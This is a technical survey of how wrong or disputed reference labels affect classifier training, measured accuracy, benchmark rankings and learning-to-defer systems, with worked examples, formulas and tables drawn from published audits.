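When a system defers a question of standards to a person, the share of recruited annotators who dissented from the majority estimates how often that person will disagree with the majority too. A company that has decided to follow majority opinion may want to know this. If it has a written policy instead, it needs reference labels from people who know how to apply that policy.

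### Training on vote distributions

Most classifiers produce a probability for each label, so they can learn from vote shares directly. In *soft-label training*, the target for a four-to-one split is 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared this with training on majority labels. It measured the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the vote shares by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical.

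| Data | Votes per case | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, vote shares | Reduction in mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, many of them disputed | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 32% |
| Sentence pairs | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 13% |
| Politeness of texts | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 16% |

Accuracy improved only on the sentence pairs, while the match with the annotators improved on all three. (The paper gives the average reduction in mismatch as 32%, but these figures average about 20%.)

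Collecting more votes can also help by correcting wrong labels. This benefit is easy to confuse with the benefit of keeping the vote distribution. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects by having 480 people relabel images of digits, with about six people per image, and training the same networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new vote shares. The new majority differed from the original label on about 3% of the ordinary handwritten digits and 33% of the blended ones.

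The table shows the gains in accuracy for the strongest network, in percentage points, measured against the new majority labels.

| Images | Gain from new majority labels | Further gain from vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, unanimous | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Handwritten, disputed | −0.2 | 2.9 |
| Blended, unanimous | 14.8 | 4.0 |
| Blended, disputed | 4.4 | 4.4 |

On the blended digits with unanimous votes, most of the improvement came from correcting the labels. Vote shares improved the match with people mainly on disputed images, where they cut the mismatch from 1.66 to 0.67 for handwritten digits and from 0.91 to 0.48 for blended ones. On unanimous images, the mismatch hardly changed. These were small networks and simple images, so the gains may not carry over to medical scans or text.

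With only a few votes per case, each label's share of the votes is imprecise. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) instead trained the model on one actual vote per case, changing the vote between rounds of training. If labels come up in proportion to their shares, the average loss is the same as in soft-label training, but training is noisier. On the CIFAR-10H photographs with five votes each, this lowered the logarithmic loss against the full set of votes from 0.586 to 0.565. With all the votes available, the two approaches were equally good. Both matched the annotators clearly better than training on majority labels did, but were only about one percentage point more accurate.

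A model trained on votes should match votes better, so these results don't show that it makes better decisions. They do suggest a way to estimate P(h | x), the distribution of answers people would give, for a case nobody has labelled. Estimating human error from that distribution still requires a correct label or a chosen standard.

If standards differ between people, a system may also need to predict what a particular person will say. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group, which worked better than modelling either the majority or every individual. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict both the spread of votes and each annotator's answers. The three best teams predicted individual answers first and calculated the spread from those predictions. For the winning team, examples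 of a person's past labels helped far more than age, gender or other background details.

Individual annotators' answers were hard to predict when there were many annotators. On a collection of online replies that 506 people had labelled as ironic or not, the best system was wrong about an annotator's answer 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. On the VariErr sentence pairs, which had only four annotators, the figures were 12.4% and 34.5%, though the leading systems there also used the annotators' written explanations, which can reveal the answer. Every annotator in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well a system could predict the answers of a moderator who has just joined.

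## How wrong reference labels change measured accuracy

Some reference labels are wrong even when every case has a single correct label. How much these errors change a person's or model's score depends on their true error rate e, the error rate η of the reference labels, and how often the answer and the reference are both wrong on the same case.

With two possible labels, an answer disagrees with the reference when exactly one of them is wrong. Let b be the probability that both are wrong. The answer alone is then wrong with probability e − b, and the reference alone with probability η − b, so the apparent error is

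a = (e − b) + (η − b) = e + η − 2b

With only two possible labels, an answer and a reference label that are both wrong must match. Each such match lowers the measured error twice, because the wrong answer counts as correct and one fewer wrong reference label is left to make a correct answer count as wrong.

### When the mistakes are independent

If mistakes in the answers and in the reference are independent, b is e × η, and the formula becomes

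a = η + (1 − 2η) × e

| True error | Apparent error, η = 5% | Apparent error, η = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 23% |
| 10% | 14% | 26% |
| 20% | 23% | 32% |

Wrong reference labels make every annotator and model look less accurate than they are, but their ranking stays the same as long as η is below one half. The difference in accuracy between any two of them shrinks by the factor 1 − 2η, so at η = 5% a true difference of five percentage points appears as 4.5. Ratios of error rates are distorted more. A model with a true error rate of 1% makes half as many mistakes as one with 2%, but at the same η their apparent error rates are 5.9% and 6.8%.

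Simulations with random label errors show the same stability. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of how safely language models behave in different countries, randomly flipped labels in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on how often its judges disagreed. The models' rankings stayed close to the original, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. The paper notes that this result does not rule out systematic bias.

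With more than two labels, the answer and the reference can both be wrong but give different labels, which counts as a disagreement. Let e be the true error rate, η the reference's error rate, b the probability that both are wrong, and s the probability that both give the same wrong label. The apparent error is then e + η − b − s. If mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels, a true error of 10% with η = 5% appears as 14.4% with ten labels and 14% with two.

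Even when η is low overall, wrong reference labels can distort the results for a rare label. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients are sick, and the reference labels 50 of them as healthy and 95 healthy people as sick. Its error rate is only 1.45%, and a doctor who is always right agrees with it on 98.55% of patients. But 545 people are labeled sick in the reference, and the doctor correctly calls 95 of them healthy, so she appears to miss 17% of the sick.

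The person's errors and the reference's errors are unlikely to be exactly independent, because some cases are harder for everyone. Suppose both are always right on four fifths of the cases, and each is wrong on a quarter of the rest, independently of the other. Both then have an error rate of 5%, but b is 1.25% and the apparent error is 7.5%, whereas full independence would give 0.25% and 9.5%. The overlap between their errors can also vary with the correct label. For this reason, *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023), which works out how often two classifiers agree given their accuracies, includes a separate term for correlated errors on each correct label.

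### How shared mistakes reverse a ranking

Once the amount of overlap differs between the people and models under test, the order can change. In these examples, 5% of the reference labels are wrong:

| | True error | Both wrong | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who is always right | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Expert whose mistakes are independent of the reference | 3% | 0.15% | 7.7% |
| Model that repeats four fifths of the reference's mistakes | 6% | 4% | 3% |
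| Model that repeats all of them and makes no others | 5% | 5% | 0% |

The perfect expert scores 95%, and the model that copies every mistake scores 100%. In general, the less accurate of two competitors scores higher if its b is larger by more than half the difference in true error. The model in the third row has a true error three percentage points higher than the expert above it, so it scores higher if its b is more than 1.5 points larger. Its b is 3.85 points larger.

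Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, give a similar example for email. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error of 0.5% can have a measured error between 5.5% and 6.5%, and a filter with a true error of 1% can have one between 5% and 7%. The worse filter can therefore appear better, with a measured error up to 1.5 percentage points lower.

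A model trained on labels from the same source as the reference labels is likely to share their mistakes, especially systematic ones rather than random slips. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) proves that if every training label has the same chance of being wrong, below one half, a method that learns to predict the noisy labels as well as possible also learns to predict the correct ones. This happens because correct labels outnumber random slips among similar cases.

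When most annotators get a kind of case wrong, the majority vote is usually wrong too. Suppose 70% of annotators mistake a certain kind of joke for hate speech, and the training and test labels are both majority votes of three annotators. About 78% of those labels will be wrong. A well-trained model will call every such joke hate speech, because that best predicts the labels. It will score 78% on these jokes despite misclassifying all of them, while a reader who classifies them all correctly will score 22%.

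The training costs of the two kinds of error differ too. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) studies a model called Laya that learned from a language model's labels. By its estimate, training labels with 3.5% random errors would lower Laya's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while the same number of errors between easily confused labels would lower it by 1.3. (Both figures are interpolations between single training runs.)

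The same language model had also produced Laya's test labels, so a second, independent labeller relabelled the test items. The two sets of labels differed on only 37 items. Counting Laya as correct when it matched either label raised its accuracy from 86.9% to 88.0%, so wrong test labels probably explain few of its apparent errors. But this check misses items on which both labellers and Laya make the same mistake.

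### Claims that a model beats people

When a panel's majority is the reference, an expert outside the panel can score above 1 − η only by sharing some of its mistakes. A model that learned from the same annotators can go higher. If it then scores 97% and the expert 94%, it is better than the expert at predicting the panel, but it may be worse at the task. (If the people under test also voted on the reference, own-vote bias works in their favour instead.)

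If we assume nothing about shared mistakes, the model is certain to be more accurate only if its lead is larger than 2η, which is ten percentage points at η = 5%. Few published leads are that large. Finding out which competitor is more accurate doesn't require relabelling the whole test, though, because a wrong reference label affects the comparison only where the two gave different answers.

Suppose a model matches the reference label on 960 of 1,000 cases with two possible labels, an expert matches it on 930, and the two disagree on 50. The model then matched the reference on 40 of those 50 and the expert on ten. If 16 of those 40 reference labels are wrong, the expert was actually right on 26 of the 50 cases and the model on 24. Those 16 errors are only 1.6% of the test labels, and a fresh panel could find them by judging the 50 cases, preferably without knowing which answer came from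 the model.

Cormack and Kołcz use this kind of comparison for spam filters. They point out that whoever settles the disagreements only has to be independent and right more than half the time, and need not be more accurate than the labels. With many disagreements, even a mediocre judge will side more often with the more accurate competitor.

Their data also show how much the choice of reference affects a score. Visitors to a website had labelled 80,476 emails as spam or not, at least twice each. The filters learned from one visitor's label per message, and the researchers scored them against three different references:

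| Reference | Best filter's error | Worst filter's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another visitor's label | 6.8% | 9.7% | 2.9 points |
| The organisers' careful labels | 1.8% | 6.0% | 4.2 points |
| Combined verdict of the filters | 0.9% | 5.4% | 4.5 points |

Visitors disagreed with each other on 10% of messages, which implies a random error rate of about 5%. This random error makes up most of the best filter's apparent error in the first row. The figures in the last row may be too low because the combined verdict shares the filters' mistakes, a risk the paper calls "group think".

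On messages where the best filter and the organisers' labels differed, another visitor's label matched the filter's significantly more often than the organisers'. If the correct label is the one most visitors would give, as Cormack and Kołcz explicitly define it, the filter was more accurate than the supposed gold standard. Under the organisers' own definition of spam, the visitor may have been wrong and the filter may have reproduced the same misunderstanding, since it learned from visitors.

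None of the changes in the order of the filters' error rates was statistically significant. However, the filter with the highest AUC against the combined verdict ranked only about eighth of 17 on AUC against the organisers' labels. This may be because AUC penalises a confident answer that contradicts a wrong label more than it penalises a hesitant one.

### Small leads near the top

As the leading models make fewer real errors, wrong reference labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. On 1,000 cases with two possible labels, a lead of one percentage point is ten cases, and correcting six wrong labels that favour the leader would reverse it. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, a benchmark for choosing the right meaning of a word, makes this argument for correcting labels before comparing systems within a point of each other. Its human reviewers changed 211 of the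 363 labels that a panel of models had flagged.

An older paper, *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, shows that label errors also pull apparent odds towards even. Suppose one of two labels is correct for 95% of a group of cases. If 5% of the reference labels are flipped at random, only 90.5% of the cases will have that label, and a model that correctly gives it a 95% probability will look overconfident.

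### Audits of image benchmarks

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) is the best-known study of errors in test labels. It covers ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. To find likely errors, the researchers had a model predict each test label without training on that case. They used the predictions to estimate how many labels were wrong, then flagged that many cases, choosing those where the predicted probability of another label most exceeded that of the given label.

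Five crowd workers checked each flagged case. They saw the existing label and the model's suggestion, and said whether the case showed the first, the second, both or neither. The existing label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it.

| Test set | Cases | Flagged | Found wrong | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 labels) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
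| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 labels) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 labels) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |

Across all ten collections, the average was at least 3.3%. Removing or correcting the errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged.

Model rankings changed greatly on the 1,428 ImageNet images whose label was wrong and for which workers agreed on a replacement. On the old labels for these images, a large model called NASNet ranked first and the much smaller ResNet-18 ranked last. On the corrected labels, ResNet-18 ranked first and NASNet 29th. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the systematic patterns in labelling errors more fully.

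The originally mislabelled images made up only about 3% of the test, too few to change the models' overall ranking. To find what share would change it, the researchers removed correctly labelled images at random. When the share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

Part of the reversal may come from how the study chose those images. A ResNet-50 flagged them and suggested the new labels, and an image counted as correctable only if workers accepted the suggestion. Models of the same family therefore had an advantage on the corrected labels, and ResNet-50 rose from 20th to second.

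The number of errors found also depends on who checks the labels and what they count as an error. When experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet images that the model had not flagged, they found problems with 16%, which puts the total near 20%. More than half of those problem images showed both the labelled object and another one. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) counts such images as correctly labelled and puts the error rate at 11.1% by one full human relabelling and 15.7% by another. The two relabellings agree on only 86% of images about whether the original label is right.

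Guo also shows that wrong labels build up in benchmarks that keep only the cases models fail. In one test, all 66 classifiers missed the same 1,892 ImageNet images, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object, which is what a designer of a hard test wants. This happened because selecting the images that every classifier missed kept about a fifth of the mislabelled images but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

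A benchmark can have many wrong labels with little effect on measured accuracy or model rankings. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that a model misclassified, and 32% of those taken from ImageNet had no correct reference label. Scoring models against the objects that people found in the images changed the best model's accuracy by about one percentage point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places.

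### Missing objects

In object detection, a model must find every object in an image and draw a box around it. If annotators overlooked a pedestrian, a model's correct detection of her counts as a false alarm. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four standard collections of photographs. Annotators first marked every possible object, with three rounds to add any that others had missed. They then drew boxes, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained.

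The number of labeled objects rose by 5% on Cityscapes, 9% on Pascal VOC, 40% on COCO and 60% on KITTI, a collection of street scenes. Most errors in the old annotations were missing objects, often small or partly hidden ones, and wrong class labels were rare.

Model rankings remained mostly stable, except on KITTI. The table shows average precision, which rises when a model finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

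| Model | Trained on KITTI's old labels | Score on old labels | Score on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |

Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, went from far behind to first under the new KITTI annotations. The other models had apparently learned to leave out the same objects as the original annotators. Some of those omissions were deliberate, because KITTI marks certain regions to be ignored and the new annotations include objects there. The change in ranking therefore reflects KITTI's labeling conventions as well as its annotators' mistakes.

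### Audits of language-model benchmarks

Recent audits have also found many errors in tests of language models. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems in its benchmark of very hard mathematics. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that removed 5.3% of 69,168 test items, ranging from 0.6% on one benchmark to 18.2% on another.

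On easy tests, wrong reference labels can account for most of the remaining measured errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked samples from fifteen benchmarks that leading models had nearly mastered. On most of them, faulty questions or answers accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. The rest were real mistakes, which developers had been able to dismiss as label noise. On most of the cleaned tests, no model of the time got a perfect score.

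*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest changes in ranking. The task is to turn a question into a database query, and the reference is the result of a query that an annotator wrote. Experts, helped by an AI reviewer, found errors in 263 of 498 examples from the BIRD benchmark and in 76 of 121 from another.

The researchers then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD examples, 48 of which needed changes, and reran 16 systems. CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to joint first, while the system in second place fell to 11th. The rank correlation between the old and new results was only 0.32. Some corrections also reworded the question or the background information, so the changes in score don't come from the corrected references alone.

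One system's score fell from 56% to 52%. In three examples where only the reference query had changed, its answer was first marked right and then marked wrong. Two of those answers, like the annotator's query, lacked the keyword that stops a database from counting duplicates.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for agreement with wrong labels across 114 models and seven benchmarks. For each question, they compare two curves, one in which the strongest models nearly always match the reference label and one in which they almost never do. They flag the question if the second curve fits the models' answers better. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong reference label, although the check also relied on language models.

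The errors came from automatic labelling rules, questions with no single best answer, and mistakes copied unchanged from older benchmarks. A copied mistake can expose a model to the same wrong answer in both training and testing.

Skywork-Reward V2 is a reward model, which rates other models' answers. On tests of such ratings, it agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models, and it ranked high on one of the leaderboards. Land and Bikel suggest that test items may have leaked into its training data, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Its answers alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

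The number of errors an audit finds can depend heavily on the auditor. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of 8,552 test items in which a person had picked which of two chatbot answers was better. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 191 of the human choices wrong. Only 118 were marked wrong by at least two of three models from different companies, and only 38 by all three. Since these are preferences, some of the 191 may be legitimate differences of opinion.

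### Correcting a score

If η is known and the mistakes are independent, we can solve the two-label formula for the true error:

e = (a − η) / (1 − 2η)

An apparent error of 14% with η = 5% gives a true error of 10%. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, study this situation and ask how many imperfectly labelled cases are worth one perfectly labelled case. Comparing the variances of the two estimates of e gives

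a(1 − a) / ((1 − 2η)² × e(1 − e))

If the true error is 10%, it takes about 1.7 noisily labelled cases to estimate it as precisely as one correctly labelled case would when the label error rate η is 5%, and 5.9 when η is 20%. If the true error is 1%, it takes 6.9 even at η = 5%. Cheap, noisy labels are therefore better value for measuring a mediocre model than for measuring an excellent one.

If the reference is wrong more often on some labels than on others, the correction needs a separate error rate for each label. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) estimates accuracy, the miss rate and the false alarm rate when the reference's error rates are known, and gives a range of plausible values for each measure.

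Often we know only an upper limit for η. If it is at most 5%, an apparent error of 14% means a true error between 10% and 14%, provided that the mistakes are independent. Without that assumption, Lam and Stork derive wider bounds. For a known η, the formula for a implies that

|a − η| ≤ e ≤ a + η

and these limits hold for any number of labels. With a = 9.5% and η = 5%, the true error could be anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%. More test cases would make a more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

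The correction sometimes gives an impossible result, which shows that one of its assumptions is false. Suppose a model disagrees with 10% of ImageNet's labels. With 1,000 possible labels, two independent mistakes rarely match, so the model's true error is about (a − η) / (1 − η), where a is the disagreement rate and η is the fraction of reference labels that are wrong. That is 4.5% if η is 5.8%, but −1.2% if η is 11.1%. If the result is too far below zero to be chance, either the estimate of η is too high or the model shares many of the reference's mistakes.

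Finding the missing quantity, b, requires better labels for at least some cases. These need to include cases where the model and the reference agree, because that is where all their shared mistakes are. Suppose a two-label test has 10,000 cases, the model and the reference each err on 5%, and they share 400 of their 500 mistakes. They disagree on 200 cases, and the model is wrong on 100 of them. Experts who check only those 200 cases will report an error rate of 1% for the model instead of 5%.

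Most of the audits described here look for errors where some model disagrees with the label. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their count is a lower bound because they miss any faulty question on which every model gives the reference answer.

Experts can estimate how common shared mistakes are by checking a random sample of the agreements. In the example, about 4% of the agreements are shared mistakes, so a sample of 300 should contain about 12. If the experts found none in 300, shared mistakes would make up at most about 1% of the agreements, with 95% confidence. This check works only if the experts don't make the same mistakes, so they may need different evidence, such as a scan of an eye that earlier graders saw only in a photograph.

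## Systems that choose between a model and a person

In *learning to defer*, a system learns from labelled cases when to answer by itself and when to hand a case to a person. Errors in the reference labels can therefore change which cases go to a person, as well as affecting scores.

The threshold rule of Okati and colleagues requires an estimate of human error for every training case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the model and the deferral rule together without these estimates. Each training example consists of a case x, its reference label y and one person's answer m. The final answer is m if the system defers and the system's own answer if it does not. The loss is 1 when the final answer differs from y and 0 otherwise.

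Networks learn through many small adjustments, most of which leave the number of errors unchanged, so training needs a smoother loss. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of possible labels and train one network to divide its probability p among all of them. The loss on each training case is

−log p(y) − 1[m = y] × log p(defer)

where 1[m = y] is 1 if the person's answer matches the reference label and 0 if it doesn't. The first term rewards the network for giving the reference label a high probability. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on cases where the person agreed with y. In use, the system takes whichever option has the highest probability.

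Suppose that 70% of tweets of a certain kind are offensive and that people label 80% of them correctly. The average loss is lowest when p is proportional to 0.7 for "offensive", 0.3 for "not offensive" and 0.8 for "defer". Dividing these by their sum, 1.8, gives probabilities of 39%, 17% and 44%, so the system defers. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising this loss leads to the best possible rule, which defers when a person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. People can beat the model's 70% if they have information that the model lacks, such as the rest of the conversation.

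The trained network contains an estimate of human error, although nobody estimates it beforehand. If u is the probability the network assigns to "defer", the implied human accuracy is u / (1 − u), which here is 0.444 / 0.556 = 80%. An imperfectly trained network might set u to 0.6, which would imply an impossible accuracy of 150%. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* avoids this by giving each expert a separate output, between 0 and 1, for the chance that the expert is right.

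One answer per case is enough because the network learns from many similar cases. If people answered 80 of 100 similar tweets correctly, the network estimates human accuracy at 80% for each of them. The estimate is therefore an average over cases the network treats as similar, even if people find some of them much harder than others.

The loss uses the reference label y twice, as the model's target and as the standard for judging the person. If y is wrong and the person is right, the model learns the wrong label and gets no reward for deferring. If y is wrong and the person gives the same label, the model is rewarded for deferring to a mistake. The proof still holds in both cases, but the rule it describes is the best one for agreeing with y.

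### Several experts and the price of asking

With several experts, the system must also choose whom to ask. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, suggest that deferring to an expert should cost

α × 1[expert wrong] + β

where α is the cost of a mistake and β is the price of asking, which the system pays even if the answer is right. Each expert can have a different α and β. In training, the reward for deferring to an expert is multiplied by one minus this cost. With a single expert, α = 1 and β = 0, the logarithmic version is the loss of Mozannar and Sontag.

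If α is 1 and β is 0.1, deferring to an expert who errs 8% of the time gives an average loss of 0.18 per case. The system should therefore keep any case on which the model's chance of error is below 18%.

Rescaling the costs can shift this boundary. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* divides the expert's cost by α + β so that it never exceeds 1, but leaves the cost of a model error at 1. The same expert's cost is then 0.18 / 1.1 ≈ 0.164, so a case with a model error of 17% goes to the expert instead of the model. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* keeps the boundary in place by rescaling both sides of the comparison.

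Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) add a guarantee for several experts that minimising their loss finds a system with no errors, if one of the chosen type exists. Errors are again disagreements with the reference label y, so such a system would also reproduce every wrong reference label.

### Missing labels, changing experts and new people

Often the only labels available are the experts' own. In *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) handle this by using CROWDLAB to combine the experts' labels with the model's predictions. They treat the consensus label as the true label y and train only on cases where CROWDLAB's confidence in it is above 0.5.

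Zhang and colleagues' system can answer alone, defer to a particular expert, or combine its own prediction with a particular expert's answer. A penalty in training keeps the average probability of answering alone above a chosen minimum. They expect that without this penalty the system would involve an expert in almost every case, because they assume experts are generally more accurate than the model.

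Own-vote bias makes the comparison between the model and the experts hard to trust during training. The model's predictions and the experts' labels both help set the consensus label, so both look more accurate than they are. Whose accuracy is overstated more depends on their weights in the consensus.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* deals with experts whose availability and accuracy change over time. After each case, the system receives feedback only on whether the answer it used was right. This requires somebody to know the correct label, and according to the paper, experts' reliability can be judged only against a consistent source of truth. In a hospital, the doctor's decision may be the only record of a deferred case. If the system used that decision as its feedback, every deferral would look correct, and it would learn to defer more often.

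A system may also have to work with somebody whose labels it has never seen. Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2026), in *L2CU*, proceed as follows:

1. Group the training annotators by the kinds of mistakes they make, using 20 labels from each annotator for each possible label.
2. Estimate one confusion matrix per group, and use it to generate more labels with the same pattern of mistakes.
3. Train a separate model for each group that takes both the case and a person's label, and gives a final answer.
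4. Ask the new person to label a small set of cases with known answers, and assign them to the group they most resemble.

This method always combines the person's answer with the model's rather than choosing between them. When correct labels are missing in training, it too uses a CROWDLAB consensus, though step 4 still needs trusted labels. Because it uses one confusion matrix per group, the generated labels are as error-prone on easy cases as on hard ones with the same consensus label.

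Pitawela and colleagues pair a new person with a model only if the model beats that person on the cases from step 4. Their results therefore come from teams in which the model is probably the stronger member.

### How reference errors change who gets a case

Consider one case x with two possible labels. Suppose that the reference is wrong with probability η(x), independently of whether the model or the person is wrong. Each of them then has an apparent error of η(x) plus 1 − 2η(x) times their true error. Subtracting one from the other leaves

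apparent gap = (1 − 2η(x)) × (model's true error − person's true error)

If η(x) is below one half, whichever of the model and the person is really better on the case still appears better. A system with unlimited human time and precise estimates would therefore assign every case correctly.

When human time is scarce, the system gives people the cases with the largest gaps, and a bad reference label shrinks a gap more than a good one does. Suppose a person has time for only one of these two cases:

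| | Model's error | Person's error | True gap | Reference error | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Case B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The system gives B to the person, and the average error on the two cases is 27.5%. Giving A to the person would have reduced it to 22.5%. This kind of mistake is likely in practice, because majority labels tend to be least reliable on cases that people find hard. The system then moves scarce human time away from those cases, even where the model does much worse than people.

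With more than two labels, gaps shrink less. If there are C labels and mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the factor is 1 − η(x) × C/(C − 1). With ten labels, the gap on case A would appear as 0.20.

A penalty for asking a person causes a similar problem even when human time is unlimited, because reference errors shrink the apparent gap in accuracy but not the penalty. Suppose a person is 15 percentage points more accurate than the model on a case, the penalty is 0.10 and η(x) is 0.20. The apparent gap is 0.09, which is less than the penalty, so the system leaves the case to the model although asking would have been worthwhile.

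If η(x) is above one half, the factor is negative and the worse judge appears better. For example, a majority of three annotators is wrong on about 78% of the jokes that 70% of people mistake for hate speech. If a model errs on 20% of those jokes, its error rate is 50 percentage points lower than a person's but appears 28 points higher, so the system will send them to people.

### When people help to set the reference

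The calculation changes if the human answer is one of the votes that set the reference. Suppose each person errs 30% of the time and a model errs 25% of the time, all independently, and the reference is the majority vote of a panel that includes the person being scored. The table shows the apparent error rates of the person, this model, and a model that never errs.

| | True error | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 30 |
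|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 21.0% | 25.4% | 29.9% |
| Model | 25% | 35.8% | 33.2% | 25.6% |
| Perfect model | 0% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 1.2% |

With three votes, people appear 14.8 percentage points more accurate than the model, although they are five points less accurate. The majority is wrong 21.6% of the time, which raises the model's apparent error from 25% to 0.216 + 0.568 × 0.25 = 35.8%, while own-vote bias lowers people's apparent error from 30% to 21%. A system trained on these figures would give every case to people and have a true error of 30% instead of 25%.

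Even a perfect model appears slightly worse than people who are wrong 30% of the time. With three votes, this happens whenever people's error rate is between about 29% and 50%. Scoring people against a separate panel of three would correctly rank the model above them, because their apparent error would rise to 38.6%.

Own-vote bias can also make a team appear to beat both of its members when it does not. Suppose half of the cases are easy and half are hard, and the model is really more accurate on both:

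| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, true error | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Model, true error | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| People, apparent error | 9% | 21% | 15% |
| Model, apparent error | 7.5% | 35.8% | 21.7% |

The system uses the apparent errors to assign cases, so it gives the hard ones to people and the easy ones to the model. The team's apparent error is 14.3%, lower than that of the model or the people alone. Its true error is 17.5%, higher than the 15% the model would have had alone.

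These examples assume that the model's mistakes are independent of the panel's. If the model learned from similar annotators and repeats their mistakes, the bias can favour the model instead.

### Where the human answers in tests come from

Testing a deferral system requires human answers for every case it might defer, and researchers often have to simulate them. *Classification Under Human Assistance* simulated them by randomly varying one expert's grade for each image in three retinal image collections. The expert's original grade also set the correct label, with the two lowest grades counting as one label and all higher grades as the other.

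This test therefore always counts the expert's recorded grade as correct, and the simulated people err only by departing from that grade, at rates the researchers chose. The results show that the algorithm can take human errors of a known size into account, and that deferring to people stops helping when those errors are large. They give no evidence about which images real doctors misread. One limitation the paper lists is its assumption that human error is known.

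CIFAR-10H has real human answers, but each annotator labelled only about 200 of the 10,000 photographs. Researchers therefore combine different people's answers into artificial experts that cover a whole test set.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* draws five, ten or 20 answers per photograph and treats each position in the list as an expert. "Expert 3" can be a different person on every photograph, so no expert has strengths of its own for the system to learn. The team's accuracy therefore stayed at 96.2% when the number of experts rose from five to 20.

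The best team was only a little over one percentage point more accurate than people alone, who averaged 94.9%. Its gain over the classifier alone, which was right on 89.0% of the photographs, was about seven points. Another result in the comparison happens to support the figure for people. A classifier trained with a loss from the 2025 paper by Mao and colleagues was right on only 6% to 8% of photographs, so its team's accuracy of about 95% must have come almost entirely from people.

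*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* forms three experts by grouping the CIFAR-10H answers, then gives them different strengths by adding noise to each expert's answers on all but four chosen labels. The first expert, for example, is reliable only on frogs, horses, ships and trucks. With the noise added, the three experts are right 43% to 45% of the time. A person who is 95% accurate on four of ten labels and guesses at random on the rest would be expected to do about as well.

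The model also had to classify grainy versions of the photographs, while the people had seen the originals. On this test, the method was right on 65.2% of cases, compared with 61.5% for a rule that picked an expert at random whenever the model's confidence was below one half. The result shows that the method can learn which expert to ask when experts have clear specialities. With the original human answers, asking any one person would have been far more accurate than either system.

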